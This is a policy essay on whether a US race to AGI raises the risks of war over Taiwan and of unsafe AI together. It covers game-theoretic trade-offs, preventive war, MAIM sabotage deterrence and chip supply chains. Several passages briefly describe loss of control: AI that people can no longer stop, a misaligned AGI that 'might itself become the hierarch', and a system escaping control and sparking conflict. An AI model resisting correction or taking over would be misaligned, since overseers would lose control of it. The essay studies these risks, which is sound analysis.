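# Racing to AGI, war over Taiwan and unsafe AI as correlated risks

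## Two dangers that are often weighed against each other

The United States and China have the world's most capable artificial intelligence industries, and many people in Washington describe their competition as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Debates about how hard to race often focus on two dangers. One is a war over Taiwan, whose factories make the chips that advanced AI depends on. The other is advanced AI that a rival controls or that no one can control. People in this debate often assume that a policy that reduces one danger must increase the other, but others argue that both dangers can rise together.

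### AGI, loss of control, racing and restraint

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it "only a theoretical possibility" for now. Donald Trump used the word more loosely, to mean AI in general, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States leads the world in "superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

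Forecasts of AGI vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems take over AI research, since each generation would then help to build a better successor. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Some strategists therefore think a lead of a few months could become a decisive advantage, large enough for one state to overpower its rivals and their nuclear deterrents.

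An AGI is unsafe if its developers deploy it before they can reliably make it do what they intend. The worst result is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Even without malice, a system pursuing a goal that its makers specified badly could harm people by using resources they need. Some warnings now come from inside the industry. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that people might lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

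Racing means speeding up AI development to reach AGI before a rival state. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to slow China's developers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. Restraint is the opposite policy of deliberately slowing or limiting the most capable AI. It is unilateral if one state does it alone and mutual if rivals agree to it.

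### Why Taiwan matters to AI

Most companies that sell AI chips design them and hire a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to make them. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), dominates production of leading-edge chips, the newest generation, which have the smallest and most efficient circuits. An industry estimate for 2019 put Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge production capacity at about nine-tenths. This is still the figure people quote most often, but TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, so it is at best a rough guide to the present share.

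Making the silicon is one step in building AI hardware. In advanced packaging, a factory joins processors and stacks of fast memory into a single unit so that data can move between them quickly enough for AI work. Other firms then build those units into servers. Taiwan has large companies at each step. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners on the island. The chip designer AMD depends on Taiwanese packaging and server firms for its competing system, and OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip. A new chip plant in Arizona therefore moves only part of the chain. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Hsiao doubts the American plants will make a meaningful difference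 before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, because they face shortages of labour and water.

Taiwan's status has been in dispute since 1949. It governs itself and elects its own leaders, but Beijing claims it as part of China and reserves the right to take it by force. The United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan but sells it weapons, and has long left open whether it would fight to defend it. In May 2026 Xi Jinping warned Trump that mishandling the issue could lead to conflict. Hsiao stresses that Beijing's claim is older than the AI boom and doesn't depend on any economic gain. Some analysts think the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island, an idea known as the silicon shield.

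### Two trade-offs

The more common trade-off is between racing, which carries some risk of war, and holding back, which means accepting a rival's AGI. Officials warn bluntly against holding back. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, in a clip that Brookings played in *The Beijing Brief* (2026), said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Even people who want to slow down accept part of this logic. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow development only by as much as their lead over China allows; beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and no one had a clear answer.

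Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the case for it as four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and some other state is racing or probably will. In their numerical example, which is a prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 units of benefit if neither races and 2 if both race; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival holds back, 2 against 0 if it races), so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

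Only the order of the numbers matters, and it rests on the large assumption that a race between both states is better for a state than falling behind alone. If a two-sided race carried a high enough chance of war or loss of control, its value would drop below 0, and a state would no longer do best by answering a race with a race. The trade-off thus holds only if the dangers of racing stay smaller than the danger of a rival's victory. It also tends to treat war and dangerous AI as risks to be weighed against each other.

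In defense of racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, so slower AI development would slow their work too. If either argument is right, racing could reduce the risk of unsafe AGI as well as the risk of a rival's AGI, and its only remaining drawback would be the risk of war.

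The other argument for a trade-off is that a war over Taiwan would be terrible but would at least halt AI. The American AI industry does depend on Taiwanese suppliers, and Hsiao writes that a conflict would threaten the industry's future. But AI would halt only if developers could not make much progress with the chips they already own, and if governments at war let the industry stall instead of redirecting what remained of it to military use. The halt would also have to last, since a delay followed by a hurried recovery might leave AGI no safer.

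Both framings assume that when one danger falls, the other rises. In the first, the policy that reduces one danger increases the other. In the second, the war itself makes unsafe AGI less likely. If this assumption is wrong, the probability of suffering both is higher than either framing implies.

### The triple risk of a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the way these trade-offs frame the choice, arguing that an American race to AGI would bring three dangers.

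One danger is that the United States loses the race, since at most one side can win. Comparing an American victory with a Chinese one leaves out the possibility that racing leads to a Chinese victory, for instance by spurring Beijing into a contest it had not yet entered.

A race could also provoke a war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and perhaps of nuclear decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A state that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage could be tempted to start a preventive war, to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both states have nuclear weapons. They still expect a race to worsen tensions over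 Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to lead to war.

The remaining danger is loss of control, which they consider new to this arms race. Racing shortens the time for safety research, draws money and people away from it, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate. A state that won the race would gain nothing if it then lost control of its system, and the AI, in their words, "might itself become the hierarch".

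On this account, racing is a common cause of war and loss of control, meaning that it raises the probability of both. The argument is qualitative. It draws on the history of arms races, theories of war and work on AI safety, and does not estimate how much racing adds to any of the three dangers. Two of its authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. That earlier paper lists preventive war and takeover by misaligned AGI among five catastrophic risks. It observes that these risks rest on substantively different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the others. A single policy can still increase several risks that are separate in this sense.

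### Whether China is racing

If China is not racing, the fourth assumption behind the case for racing is weak, and an American sprint might create the opponent that the United States fears. Rendall and colleagues say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they say that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. They add that Washington's own conduct is mixed, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some powerful chips to China.

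Chinese policy documents mostly fit this reading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. This support is less independent than it seems, because the article rests on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper. But *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes officials as intent on spreading AI through the economy under state supervision.

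ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* tested the claim in early 2025 by staging a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer cited a 2023 Politburo call to develop AGI. The sceptic answered that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that the industry ministry's AGI projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips while American firms were building clusters of 100,000. The sceptic also compared a Bank of China programme worth about $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year that backers intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger, above all on government policy, but warned that its verdict would change if China centralised resources and the official tone shifted.

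Some of that evidence is out of date, and it is no longer safe to argue that China is not spending seriously. OhmyNews, in *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged a $29.6 billion loan as it prepared to raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. ChinaTalk's sceptic had used Amazon's $77.8 billion in 2024 to show how far behind Chinese firms were. American spending has also grown since then, however, and ByteDance may be spending to meet demand rather than to race to AGI, since daily use of its AI services nearly tripled in the first half of 2026.

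Chinese developers' statements about their aims are more telling. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as their goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist describes self-improving AI as a plain idea. The blogger's impression is that Chinese firms have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The Russian outlet sia.ru, citing the South China Morning Post, reports in *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* that the state adviser Gao Wen has rejected limits on AI development based on fears of losing control. Hsiao describes a proposal by Chinese regulators to bar companies from using foreign manufacturers, including TSMC, to make advanced chips. That would be the kind of technology control whose absence Rendall and colleagues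 cite, though a wish for self-sufficiency would also explain it.

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. Officials who print such a warning are at least taking very powerful AI seriously, which could lead them to seek an agreement with Washington or to pursue a programme of their own.

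Rendall and colleagues are probably right about the Chinese government, since none of this evidence reveals a state programme to reach AGI before the United States. Their case is weaker for Chinese companies, which could come close to AGI even if Beijing never decides to race. VandeHei puts them about half a year behind the American frontier but concedes that no one can measure the gap firmly. If Washington is convinced that China is racing, it will act on that belief even if the belief is false, and Beijing may then feel compelled to follow.

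### Four causal links

Whether the risks of war and unsafe AGI rise together depends on four causal links, any of which could be weak or run in the opposite direction.

- Racing to war: a race may frighten a rival into attacking or make a crisis over Taiwan harder to contain. A strong lead might instead deter an attack.
- Racing to unsafe AGI: developers in a hurry may cut safety work, unless the leader uses its margin to do more of it.
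- War to AI development: a war could starve the industry of chips, or lead governments to pour money into military AI and drop the precautions they observed in peacetime.
- AI failure to war: a system that escapes control or misreads a crisis could start a conflict, for example if a rival government took its actions for a deliberate attack.

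## How fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war

A race to AGI could tempt one side to start a preventive war before the other grows too strong. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* distinguishes this from preemptive war, in which a state attacks because striking first brings an advantage. A state that starts a preventive war may be in no immediate danger.

### The commitment problem

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that they sometimes fail because states have reasons to hide or exaggerate their strength, so each can misjudge what the other would gain by fighting. He also showed that war can break out even without any misjudgment if the balance of power is shifting.

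A rising state and a declining one could agree now on a division of territory or influence that reflects their present strength. But once the rising state is stronger, it could demand a better deal, and no higher authority can make it keep the old one. Even if it sincerely promises not to use its new strength, the declining state can't count on that promise. The declining state therefore compares fighting now, while it still has a good chance of winning, with the worse settlement it expects later. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

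In the simplest version, the declining state attacks if it expects to lose more from its shrinking share of the bargain than from a war. As an invented example, suppose a state has a share of 0.5 of whatever it is contesting with its rival. Its share would fall to 0.1 if the rival's AGI were decisive, a loss of 0.4, and would stay at 0.5 if it were not. A war would stop the rival from getting AGI, but the state would lose the equivalent of 0.25 by fighting it.

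If the state's leaders think there is a 20% chance that AGI is decisive, their expected loss is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. This is below the cost of war, so they don't attack. At 80%, the expected loss is 0.32, which is above the cost of war, so they attack. The expected loss equals the cost at 62.5%. The rival's technology is the same in every case and only the leaders' beliefs differ, so they could go to war over an AGI that would never have been decisive.

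AGI may make the commitment problem unusually severe, because an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the leader could also use its advantage to interfere with its rival's AI projects. By the time a state had proof that it was falling behind, it might be too late to respond.

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, says rivals also have reason to fear that a superintelligence might take over if its makers fail to control it. An American promise not to exploit AGI would not remove this fear, because Beijing could fully trust the promise and still worry that the Americans could not control the system. Careless development therefore gives a rival an extra motive to attack, which is one way the risks of war and unsafe AGI could rise together.

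Rendall and colleagues mention the more hopeful possibility that AGI could help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments, which would address the underlying problem. But this help would come only once AGI existed, and the declining state has to decide before then whether to attack.

### When an attack would be most tempting

Burdette and Demelash, who work at RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the armed forces, apply this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They list variables that affect the risk of preventive war and use them to analyse three scenarios. The four main variables, as quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, are the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its costs, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable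 anyway.

The RAND researchers quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first state to stay ahead. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, expects something closer to this slow spread. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he assumes that AGI will not appear before the 2030s and that major economies and militaries will then need more than a few years to absorb it.

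An attack also has to work. A project that depends on a few enormous data centres is easier to stop than one that uses many smaller sites. Mueller also lists chip foundries, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them as possible targets, and an attacker could use anything from missiles to hackers and assassins. With so many targets, an attacker could probably do some damage, but it might not last. The owners could rebuild a data centre, and a copy of a model can survive the loss of the machines that ran it.

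The danger of attacking a rival's AGI project depends heavily on the method. Missile strikes on American or Chinese data centres would risk a war between nuclear powers, while a covert cyberattack might not provoke open retaliation. Leaders also have less to lose by attacking if they think war is inevitable, or if they expect the rival to make intolerable demands once it is stronger.

These variables change the result of the earlier example. If a war has only a 50% chance of stopping the rival's AGI, it prevents half of the expected loss. At an 80% belief that AGI is decisive, war would prevent a loss of 0.16 but cause a loss of 0.25, so the state would no longer attack. But a covert attack with the same chance of success that caused a loss of only 0.05 would be worth trying if the state's belief that AGI is decisive were above 25%. Sabotage is therefore much easier to justify than war, as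 long as it doesn't lead to war.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both findings rest on judgements about scenarios, since there is no data on wars over AGI.

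The finding about monopolies matters for the case for racing because it suggests that a state with AGI may be more likely to attack than a rival trying to stop it, such as China bombing American data centres before the United States reached AGI. A state that already had AGI would no longer have to guess how powerful the technology was, and might be able to use it to attack more effectively and with fewer resources. If the winner is the more likely attacker, winning the race does not end the danger of war.

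Some American analysts already discuss attacks of this kind. Jacob Stokes, who studies China's foreign and defence policy, has written that if China came close to AGI through a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before China finished building it. In March 2026, during a more conventional war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

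Clark thinks the risk depends mainly on whether leaders come to believe in very powerful AI. If so, persuading governments to take AGI seriously could make war more likely, because officials who believe the warnings may be more willing to use force. Supporters of racing face a similar problem, because their main reason to race, the belief that AGI would be decisive, is also a rival's main reason to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) develops this point into a general argument against racing.

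### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists want to use the fear of attack to create stability. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter each other from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any such bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is Meta's head of AI.

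A state could start by spying to find out how far its rival has got. It could then use hackers or insiders to disrupt the training of new models and, as a last resort, attack data centres with missiles. If each side knows the other can do this, neither has much to gain from racing to superintelligence. The proposal tries to solve the commitment problem without relying on trust, since the weaker state can still stop its rival whatever the rival has promised.

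One objection is that the threat of sabotage may be unreliable. Nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack, which is hard to miss, while a state that relied on sabotage would have to notice a dangerous project before it succeeded. This could be hard because much AI progress consists of code and data on private computers, and because it is unclear when ordinary commercial research becomes a bid for dominance. Mueller points out that a rival can go right up to a clear red line, but if the line is vague, the rival is unsure what will bring retaliation.

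Sabotage might also be hard to deter. Mueller and two colleagues have compared it to an exchange in chess, because a state that was losing the race might sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy more valuable ones on the other side. A threat to respond in kind would not deter such a state, so its rival would have to threaten something worse. The victim of an attack might also not know whom to punish, because a skilled attacker can hide its part in a cyberattack. In a tense period, a government could even mistake an ordinary technical failure for sabotage.

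The other main objection is that the threats could themselves lead to war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI, and prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accepts threats of force in extreme cases, but only to enforce safety standards that states have already defined, so a state would know what it had to do to avoid an attack.

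Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that a rival has less reason to think an attack would work. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres remaining vulnerable because the threat of sabotage restrains their owner. A state that started to protect its data centres would make later attacks less effective, but it would also warn its rival that the chance to attack was disappearing. The danger could therefore be greatest while the protections are being built.

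Deterrence will fail because the prize for getting AGI first is too large, according to a piece published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In that case, each state would be likely to rush to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could, rather than attack. The same fear that might cause a war could therefore cause an AI disaster instead. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is a little more optimistic. It models a race that includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could give rivals a reason to cooperate.

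### Arms races and attacks on nuclear programmes

There has been no past race to AGI, but states have often faced rivals that were growing stronger. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, Lee studied twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945 to see why some led to war and others didn't. Lee argues that war was likely if the declining state planned for a war of manoeuvre, which promises a quick result, and unlikely if it planned for a war of attrition. This explanation fits a large majority of the cases. Twelve cases from before the nuclear age are limited evidence about the United States and China, but they suggest that decline alone is not enough to cause war, and that leaders must also see a quick way to win.

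Statistical studies of arms races cover more cases but have produced conflicting results. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race and only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted many pairs of opponents in the world wars as separate cases, so that a couple of very large wars produced most of the effect. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different measures. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up led to war, and ten of the thirteen wars in his data began without one.

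Both studies began with disputes that had already broken out, so neither could show whether arms races prevent disputes by deterring both sides. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead looked for arms races among strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not the rivals were in a dispute at the time. They found that an arms race made both disputes and war more likely. This is evidence against the view that matching a rival's build-up keeps the peace. It is weaker evidence that arms races cause war, because states also buy weapons when they already expect to fight. Another reason for caution is that the link Susan Sample found between build-ups and war in earlier periods largely disappears after 1945.

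These studies also measure military build-ups, whereas the AI race is mostly between companies selling commercial products. The studies support the general claim that an intense military rivalry is dangerous, but we can't use them to estimate how much an AGI race would add to the existing rivalry between the United States and China.

Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer match, because the attacker aims to stop a rival from acquiring one particular technology. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear programme, beginning a twelve-day war in which the United States also bombed Iranian nuclear sites. American officials studied ways to stop China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet leaders weighed a strike on it in 1969, but both governments decided against attacking.

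In a 2010 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two states' foreign policy interests were far apart. All three conditions would at least partly hold for an American president worried about a Chinese AGI project, since the two countries fought in Korea, China is a one-party state, and the two disagree about much of Asia's future.

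These attacks had mixed results. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing with a larger, secret weapons programme, so the attack may have delayed Iraq but made it more determined. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. However, the United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iraq, Syria and Iran could not do. The record is therefore a better guide to covert sabotage, which states have been willing to try, than to missile strikes between nuclear powers.

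### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the same RAND collection as Mueller, Kreps argues that reaching AGI sooner could make war less likely by shortening the period before it, which she thinks is the most dangerous time. During that period, governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are, and a state that can't judge a rival's strength or intentions tends to assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba.

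Kreps also expects AGI to be useful in a crisis. It could simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and show leaders consequences they had overlooked. If rival governments used similar models, they might come to share expectations about which actions were dangerous. She does not want states to rush to AGI in secret, and her argument assumes that governments can see roughly how capable each other's systems are, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that a state that discloses more than its rival could be at a disadvantage.

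Her argument works best against wars caused by misjudgement. But under the commitment problem, a declining state may attack even with perfect information. In the earlier example, clear evidence that AGI was decisive could raise the leaders' belief from 20% to 80% and cause the war that uncertainty had prevented. Clear evidence that it was not decisive would lower their belief and make war less likely. Transparency therefore helps only if the truth is reassuring, or if states also have some way to make promises binding.

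RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. Speed has a further drawback, since rapid change is one of the conditions that Burdette and Demelash associate with preventive attack. Racing may also save little time. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task that people do on a computer. Kreps makes a good case for openness, but openness does not require a race, and a race gives each side more reason to keep secrets.

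### Why leaders might not attack

Leaders might never believe in AGI strongly enough to fight over it. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. Espionage would then be far more useful to China than sabotage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a private company's AGI. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a state with AGI may still struggle to turn it into wealth, power and influence.

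Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason for restraint. In the example, the declining state can lose at most 0.4, so if its leaders expected a war to do more damage than that, they would not attack even if they were certain that AGI was decisive. A nuclear war would surely be worse than almost any loss of influence. The calculation changes only if leaders think AGI threatens their state's survival, for instance because it could take away their nuclear deterrent.

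Thirty years after his account of preventive war, Fearon argued that AGI is very unlikely to do this. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 2% of China's population, yet its arsenal makes it extremely dangerous to invade. If AGI made a country much richer or gave it far better conventional forces, a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy its cities. To prevent that, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

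A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could test the whole attack beforehand. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make a strike harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or making random choices that no computer could predict. Even a perfect missile defence would not rule out retaliation, since a state could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or hide them off the coast.

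This is a strong reply to the claim that the first state to reach AGI could disarm its rivals, but it has limits. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could manipulate or blackmail a country's leaders on a large scale, though he considers this fanciful. He takes no position on AI systems that are themselves a threat to people. Countermeasures also take time to build, and some would be alarming in themselves. For example, hiding nuclear weapons inside a rival's territory might preserve deterrence in theory, but the rival would feel threatened if it found one.

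A government could also panic over an AGI that had little chance of disarming it. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AGI improves its chances of success. He is more concerned about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike and feels pressure to act first. A race to AGI could increase this danger of preemptive war even if nobody planned a preventive attack on a data centre. Fearon describes such a crisis as an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may bid higher. The race is therefore more likely to cause a war by making an existing dispute harder to control than by starting a new one, and the most dangerous dispute between the United States and China is over Taiwan.

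## How the AI race changes the stakes in Taiwan

China claimed Taiwan decades before anyone tried to build AGI, and it might attack the island for reasons unrelated to chips. The AI race can make war more or less likely only by changing what leaders in Beijing and Washington think they would gain or lose by fighting. How much that matters depends on how close the two sides already are to war.

### How likely an attack looks now

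Much of the concern about timing stems from Xi's instruction that his armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), be ready by 2027 to take Taiwan. In March 2026, however, American intelligence agencies concluded that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*. *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) reports that the agencies also think Chinese officials see a high risk that an invasion from the sea would fail.

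By October, American officials had become more confident that China would not invade before 2028. *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives their two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign has slowed military preparations and cut the active membership of the military's commanding body from seven to two, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term in a row, the officials expect China to consider using force more seriously.

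That outcome now looks more likely. In local elections on 28 November 2026, the DPP won 10 of the 22 top posts, up from five in 2022, although the opposition Kuomintang held Taipei and New Taipei. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result improves the DPP's chances in 2028. The Kuomintang favours more dialogue with Beijing, but a Kuomintang victory might not bring unification closer, since large majorities in Taiwan oppose it, according to *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025).

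Trump and Xi have met three times this year and say they want stable relations. In a warning to Trump in May, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". After hosting Xi in Washington in September, Trump said of Taiwan only that the subject had come up and that Xi understood his position.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state outlet. IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* points out that this is established American policy. Beijing wants Washington to go further and oppose independence. Since May, Trump has also held back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion,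 which he calls a "negotiating chip". Beijing therefore has some reason to hope that it will get more by bargaining than by fighting.

AI hardly appears in these official judgements. *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan* (Yang, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies expect Beijing's decision to depend on factors such as the PLA's readiness, Taiwan's politics and whether the United States would intervene. This is mild evidence that chips are secondary. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the coming year, so it is a poor guide to how Beijing would act if AGI looked close in 2029.

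### Blockade and invasion

China could invade Taiwan and try to seize it, or blockade the island, cutting off trade until Taipei gave in. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, so a long blockade could shut down chip plants by cutting off their power, even if no missile hit them.

China could also put pressure on Taiwan without declaring a blockade. According to Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot*, analysts think military drills, ship inspections and restricted zones could be enough to scare off insurers and shipping companies. The Irish Times' *War games around Taiwan* (2026) discusses a more violent option, a "blockade by fire", which could cut off the island's supplies while limiting disruption to other countries.

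Taiwan's defence ministry believes China can't yet mount an amphibious assault. According to the ministry's 2026 review, China's exercises around the island in recent years have all centred on blocking its sea lanes (described in The Straits Times, *‘Unpredictable’ China strengthening air and sea control nearby, says Taiwan*). That makes a blockade the option China has practised most, although the ministry also sees these exercises as preparation for an invasion.

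For the AI race, a blockade differs from an invasion mainly because it could stop chip exports without destroying the plants, known as fabs, that make the chips. China could then offer to let exports resume in return for concessions. An invasion would probably leave the fabs useless to everyone. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force because its plants depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

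A blockade has its own drawbacks for Beijing. It would take time to work, and American officials think China has learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it should move quickly. It would also leave Washington to decide whether to break the blockade by force. An American president who feared losing the AI race might be more willing to do so.

### Export controls and the silicon shield

The phrase "silicon shield", which the journalist Craig Addison popularised in a 2001 book, covers two claims: that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason. The AI race may weaken the first claim and strengthen the second.

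American export controls are the main reason to think that China's dependence on TSMC is becoming a weaker deterrent to war. If Chinese companies can't buy TSMC's best chips, China has less to lose from a war that stops their production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that this could remove one of Beijing's reasons for restraint.

How much China would lose if TSMC's fabs closed depends on American policy, which keeps changing. After years of tightening export controls, Washington agreed in December 2025 to let selected Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its best. TSMC has to make every H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, so the sales would give Chinese firms a renewed interest in keeping the fabs open.

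By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. The figures come from a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). But approvals don't always lead to sales, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

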